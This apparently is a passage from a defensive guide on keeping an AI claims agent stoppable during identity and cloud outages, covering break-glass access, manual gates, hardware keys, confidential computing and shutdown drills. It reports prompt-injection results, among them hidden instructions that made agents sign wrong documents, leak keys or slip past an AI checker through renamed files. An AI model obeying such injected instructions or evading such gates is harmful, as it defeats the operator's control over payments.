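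Such an account helps if the phone network fails or a badly written rule locks everyone out, but not if Entra is down, because the account signs in through Entra. For that case, the insurer needs an account outside Entra, such as an emergency user in AWS.

The AWS user should have an access key as well as a password. Console sign-ins failed for many such users in October 2025, but a key works from the command line without the sign-in page. AWS similarly tells customers who use its failover switches to save the addresses beforehand and avoid the web console.

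### An emergency role prepared in advance

If sign-in fails at a company that runs its programs on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers, administrators can lose the server access they need to repair the fault. AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* describes creating a role with full rights over the servers and keeping it for emergencies. An administrator in a separate AWS account can then take on the role directly, without the identity provider that normally handles sign-in.

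The administrator must have passed a second sign-in check within the past hour and must attach their own user name to the session, so that the logs show who did what. The user name requirement prevents anyone from taking on the role through AWS's web console. A supervisor who has only used the console would need training or a technician's help.

AWS warns that the emergency role gives permission but no network connection, so an administrator at home may still be unable to reach a private server. The role also becomes a single point of failure if the company has removed all other administrator access, so AWS advises keeping a second way in.

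A payments company that AWS does not name tested the role in more than 50 AWS accounts before reorganising them, and had no lockouts. This shows that a large company can set up the role reliably. It is weaker evidence that the role would work in an emergency, because the reorganisation was planned and AWS reports no identity outage during it. The role also depends on AWS's Security Token Service, which had errors in Northern Virginia twice during the October outage.

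### A second way to sign in

AWS also describes a backup for its single sign-on service, in which a customer connects its identity provider directly to its AWS accounts. Staff sign in with their usual credentials. The customer has to set this up beforehand, because a disruption may also prevent administrators from creating the roles the backup needs.

The backup still depends on the identity provider. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* tells customers to design procedures for different kinds of failure, such as an outage at the identity provider or a faulty change to its connection with the cloud. The next table compares the insurer's options based on how each one works, not on tests.

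| What has failed | Emergency account in Entra | Direct sign-in from Entra to AWS | Emergency user in AWS | Local account on the connector's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phone app that confirms sign-ins | Works | Fails for ordinary accounts | Works with its own security key | Works |
| AWS's single sign-on service | Works only with the direct connection | Works | Works | Works |
| Entra ID | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
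| AWS's sign-in systems | Cannot reach AWS | Fails | May fail | Works |

Every extra way in gives an attacker another target. When a supervisor leaves the company, someone must also remove her from every directory and change any shared password she knew.

### Static stability

AWS uses the term "static stability" for systems that keep working through a failure without anyone having to change them. It considers the recovery methods that need the fewest changes to be the most reliable. An operator can apply this to the stop path by creating in advance every account, rule and server the path needs.

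AWS re:Post lists creating or changing permissions during a failover as a common mistake. Companies usually make it unintentionally, because they never tested the plan and didn't notice that it included this step. The insurer makes the same mistake if it plans to block its agent with a new rule, because AWS would have to accept and spread that rule during the failover. Setting a flag that the payment system already checks requires no new permissions.

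Spare capacity costs money. In AWS re:Post's example, a service needs six servers, spread over three zones. To keep six running after losing a zone, without starting new ones, the company runs three in each zone, which raises the total by 50 per cent to nine. The insurer's console is much smaller. If it runs on one server at AUD 150 a month, a spare doubles the monthly bill to AUD 300, which is little more than one duplicate payment.

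Some designs only move the dependency. AWS suggests that companies avoid changing account-wide rules in an emergency by having the identity provider add a label to an administrator's session that the existing rules already check for. The company then depends on the identity provider instead of the control plane for those rules.

Static stability also keeps a faulty agent running through an outage. An operator therefore wants the agent's stop mechanism to be statically stable, but the agent's permission to act can be a lease that expires unless renewed.

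### A gate that staff can close by hand

The insurer controls its payment system, so it can add a check there. Before each payment, the system reads a setting on its own disk and refuses orders from the agent if the setting is "closed". Staff change the setting with a local account or a physical switch, so the check works even if every outside provider is down.

The gate should stay closed after a restart, and the insurer could require two people to reopen it. Closing the gate, like shutting down the connector, does not stop the agent's emails. The insurer would have to route those emails through its own server to stop them too.

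A gate can also check an agent's tool calls while it is open. In the system by Bodea and colleagues, a program outside the agent's reach compares every call with written rules, such as a list of permitted email addresses or a limit of one purchase. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in the agent's input, 90 to 100 per cent of the attacks succeeded without the rules, depending on the type of attack, and none succeeded with them. Each check took about 40 milliseconds. However, the researchers wrote the rules for these particular attacks, and for one type the system protected the user by asking for confirmation.

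The rules did not fully restore the agent's usefulness either. With the best of three models, the agent made the right tool call for 99 per cent of requests in normal conditions, 71 per cent under attack, and 81 per cent under attack with the rules on.

An AI model is an unreliable check on what an agent signs. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) had a model check whether an agent was about to sign the document its user had named, "contract.txt". The model blocked a substitute called "appendix_b.txt" every time, but when they renamed the substitute "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the model never blocked it in 60 trials.

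A simpler check worked better. The operator stored a digital fingerprint of the approved document before the agent read anything from outside, and the gate rejected any document that didn't match. Sambrook and Sovio suggest doing the same for payments by recording the amount and recipient before the agent reads an invoice. The insurer could record the customer's bank account when it sells the policy, but it usually can't know a claim's amount in advance, so a person still has to approve the amount.

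### A second model or cloud provider

Having a second AI lab's model available lets the agent keep working when the first lab has an outage or withdraws a model. This does not help the supervisor stop the agent, and it gives her another key to revoke. The insurer also has to test its instructions, limits and tools with both models.

An operator has good reason to test a backup model as thoroughly as the main one, because models can have quite different weaknesses. In Sambrook and Sovio's attacks, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B tried to sign the wrong document in 11 of 24 trials but never revealed a secret key in 12. DeepSeek-V4-Flash signed the wrong document once in 24 trials but revealed the key in 6 of 12. An operator that switched between these models during an outage would reduce one risk and increase the other. Results for the same model can also vary between hosting companies. Attacks on gpt-oss-120b,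 an open model from OpenAI, succeeded in 21.7 per cent of trials at one host and 14.6 per cent in a later run at another. These models are not the strongest available, so the rates may not apply to others.

An operator can keep a spare console or a complete copy of the agent on a second cloud. A spare console is cheap and may help the supervisor, provided it doesn't use the same identity provider as the main console. A copy of the agent costs far more, because staff must keep two sets of permissions, software and data matching and make sure the two copies never both settle the same claim.

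Backup systems can themselves cause outages. In November 2026, Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, had an outage that affected more than 10,000 companies. Kerravala reports that the cause was an unintended connection between Workday's disaster recovery system and its live databases. A second cloud may also share a dependency with the first.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing addresses the risk that a cloud company, or an intruder in its systems, reads or changes what an agent is doing. The processor encrypts the program's memory so that the cloud company cannot read it. The processor can also produce an attestation, which is a signed statement of which software is running. The operator checks this statement before sending any data.

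Omega, the system by Bodea and colleagues, runs many agents inside one protected virtual server and extends the protection to the graphics processor that runs the model. In tests using tasks on simulated websites, each step took 7 per cent longer on average than on ordinary virtual servers and 36 per cent longer than in containers, a lighter way of separating programs. Omega was 5 to 20 per cent faster than a setup that gave each agent its own protected server.

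Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent. Omega can store and reuse most of these results. These delays hardly matter for an agent that processes 40 claims a day.

The tested prototype lacked one of the design's main protections, which uses processor privilege levels to separate agents from the software that supervises them. The researchers estimate that this protection would add at most 0.03 per cent to the running time, counting only the time spent switching between levels. The tests do not show that the separation works.

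*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) tests a narrower use of attestation, in which an agent's safety filter runs in protected hardware so that users can check that nobody has changed it. The check detected all three kinds of tampering that the researchers simulated. Filtering and producing responses took 25 to 38 per cent longer, and each attestation added about 100 milliseconds.

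*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system that repeats the check while agents run on supercomputers. With one check per second, the system detected a change after half a second on average and slowed a mixed workload by 1.1 per cent with 10 agents and 4.0 per cent with 500. Checking every ten seconds uses less computing power but raises the average detection time to five seconds.

### Credentials tied to hardware

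A hardware keystore, such as the TPM security chip in many computers, keeps an intruder from copying an agent's key. The chip creates the key and uses it to sign requests, but never releases it. If a technician shuts down or disconnects the machine, nobody else can use the key.

Sambrook and Sovio connected an agent to such a chip. A signature took about 341 milliseconds, compared with about 1 millisecond for a software version. That is fast enough for one claims agent, but with 20 agents at once, the average request took 31 seconds and 67 of 100 requests failed, mostly because the agents' five-minute sessions ran out while they waited. The software version handled 20 agents in 0.17 seconds on average. The researchers did not test the larger hardware modules that companies buy for this purpose.

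The chip protects the key from theft, but it also cannot check whether a request is legitimate. With the key in hardware but the other checks off, hidden instructions made agents sign the wrong document in 22 per cent of 72 trials. With the fingerprint check on, none of these attacks succeeded, so the gate is what protects the key from misuse.

*Agent Authenticator* proposes a fuller design. The agent has a separate hardware key for each service, and a person signs a statement of what the agent may do with it. The software around the agent, rather than the model, determines which service is asking, so a false website cannot trick the model into using the wrong key. The paper applies the design to five real incidents and concludes that it would have blocked or contained all five, but this is a judgment, since nobody has built the full system yet.

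| Work | What it protects | Measured cost | What the operator must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodea and colleagues | The agent's data and model from the cloud company | Steps 7% slower than on ordinary virtual servers | AMD's and NVIDIA's chips and attestation |
| *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* | A safety filter from unnoticed changes | 25–38% more time, plus 100 ms per attestation | The protected hardware and its attestation |
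| *Attestation is All You Need* | Running agents from unnoticed changes | 1.1% with 10 agents, 4.0% with 500 | The system that checks the attestations |
| Sambrook and Sovio | Signing keys from copying | 341 ms per signature | The chip and the computer's operating system |
| *Agent Authenticator* | Keys from copying and use at the wrong service | Not measured | Hardware and cloud vendors' attestation, and the identity provider |

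These designs replace some trust in a cloud company with trust in a chip maker. Omega's protection depends on the hardware working correctly, and it doesn't cover physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use. The operator also comes to depend on the attestation service. If the agent needs a fresh attestation to start, a failure of that service can keep it from restarting.

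Some of the research has not been tested on real hardware. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) tested a method for tying an agent's records to a particular machine, but used a software imitation of a TPM on one developer's computer. The test shows that the steps fit together but, as the paper notes, provides no evidence about the security of a real chip.

### A drill with the identity provider blocked

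Microsoft sells Chaos Studio, a service that causes faults on purpose. Microsoft's *Proving application resilience on Azure with Chaos Studio* includes a ready-made outage of Entra ID among its tests. Microsoft's *Experiment templates now available in Azure Chaos Studio* (2023) describes an earlier version that works by changing network rules. The insurer runs its agent on AWS, but its staff could create the same fault by blocking Entra's addresses on a test network.

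1. Build a test copy of the agent, the tunnel and the payment system, with payments that go nowhere. Tell the security team about the drill, so that it doesn't mistake the alerts for an attack.
2. Put the supervisor's and the technician's computers on the test network. Otherwise, they will sign in normally and the drill will prove nothing.
3. Sign the supervisor out, since an existing session may survive the block. A later drill can test what happens if she stays signed in.
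4. Block the identity provider and make the agent send one duplicate payment a minute.
5. Ask the supervisor to stop the agent, using only the written instructions.
6. Take the time of the last payment from the payment system's log, not from the console.
7. Remove the block and watch whether the agent starts again by itself.

The record might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Time | What happened | Duplicates paid so far |
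|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The block begins and the agent sends its first duplicate | 1 |
| 10:04 | An alert reaches the supervisor by phone | 5 |
| 10:06 | She cannot sign in to the console | 7 |
| 10:09 | She reaches the technician | 10 |
| 10:11 | He finds that the connector's machine also uses Entra | 12 |
| 10:26 | He gets the local password from the safe and logs in | 27 |
| 10:27 | He shuts down the connector before the next payment | 27 |

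In this example, the team lost 15 of the 27 minutes because the technician did not know he would need the local password. At the more realistic rate of five duplicates an hour, the insurer would have lost two or three payments. The 27 minutes is the figure to reduce, because the next fault may be faster or more expensive.

The drill should also include attempts that must fail. AWS recommends trying to take on the emergency role without the second sign-in check, and again with one that is more than an hour old. If either attempt works, the role has been open to anyone with a stolen password or an old session.

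Blocking the network only tests for an identity provider that doesn't respond. The insurer needs separate drills for one that returns wrong responses or has been breached. One of those drills could start with a stolen copy of the agent's token.

### Priorities for a small team

A team with one agent and little money could take these steps in order:

1. Put limits and a manual gate in the systems that the agent acts on.
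2. Give two people a way to close the gate or shut down the connector without the usual identity provider.
3. Print the instructions and phone numbers.
4. Set up two break-glass accounts with physical security keys, and an alert for each use.
5. Hold a drill every quarter.

Four drills a year take 24 hours of staff time if three people spend two hours on each. The team can leave out a second cloud and confidential computing unless it handles especially sensitive data. If it can take only one step, it should choose the first, because limits and a gate help in an outage, after a theft and when the model makes a mistake.

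This order rests more on reasoning than on measurement. The guidance from AWS and Microsoft includes no data comparing how customers with and without these preparations fared in a real outage. Drills clearly reveal mistakes in a plan, but no one has measured how much faster they make people in a real emergency.

### Priorities for a bank or hospital

A bank or hospital has more agents, more suppliers and more to lose, so it should add a second sign-in route and a spare console in another cloud. It should also review its suppliers' suppliers every year, using its contractual rights to get the information. Confidential computing may be worth its modest cost for agents that read patients' records or account data, but the prototypes are too new to replace limits on what those agents can read.

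A bank will not necessarily be safer if it runs more of its systems itself. Kerravala reports that on 16 November 2026, many JPMorgan Chase customers could not log in or move money for much of the day because of a software bug in the bank's on-premises hardware systems. A bank's review should therefore consider what would happen if its own data centre failed, as well as its providers.

The US health privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals to have a procedure for emergency access, and Microsoft provides guidance on how break-glass accounts fit that requirement. Hospitals also have to plan for the harm that stopping an agent can do. Discharge letters can wait a day if the agent that drafts them is stopped, but if an agent that passes on urgent test results is stopped, staff need another way to get those results within minutes. The hospital's drill should therefore measure both how long it takes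 to stop the agent and how long it takes until a nurse or doctor is doing the agent's work.
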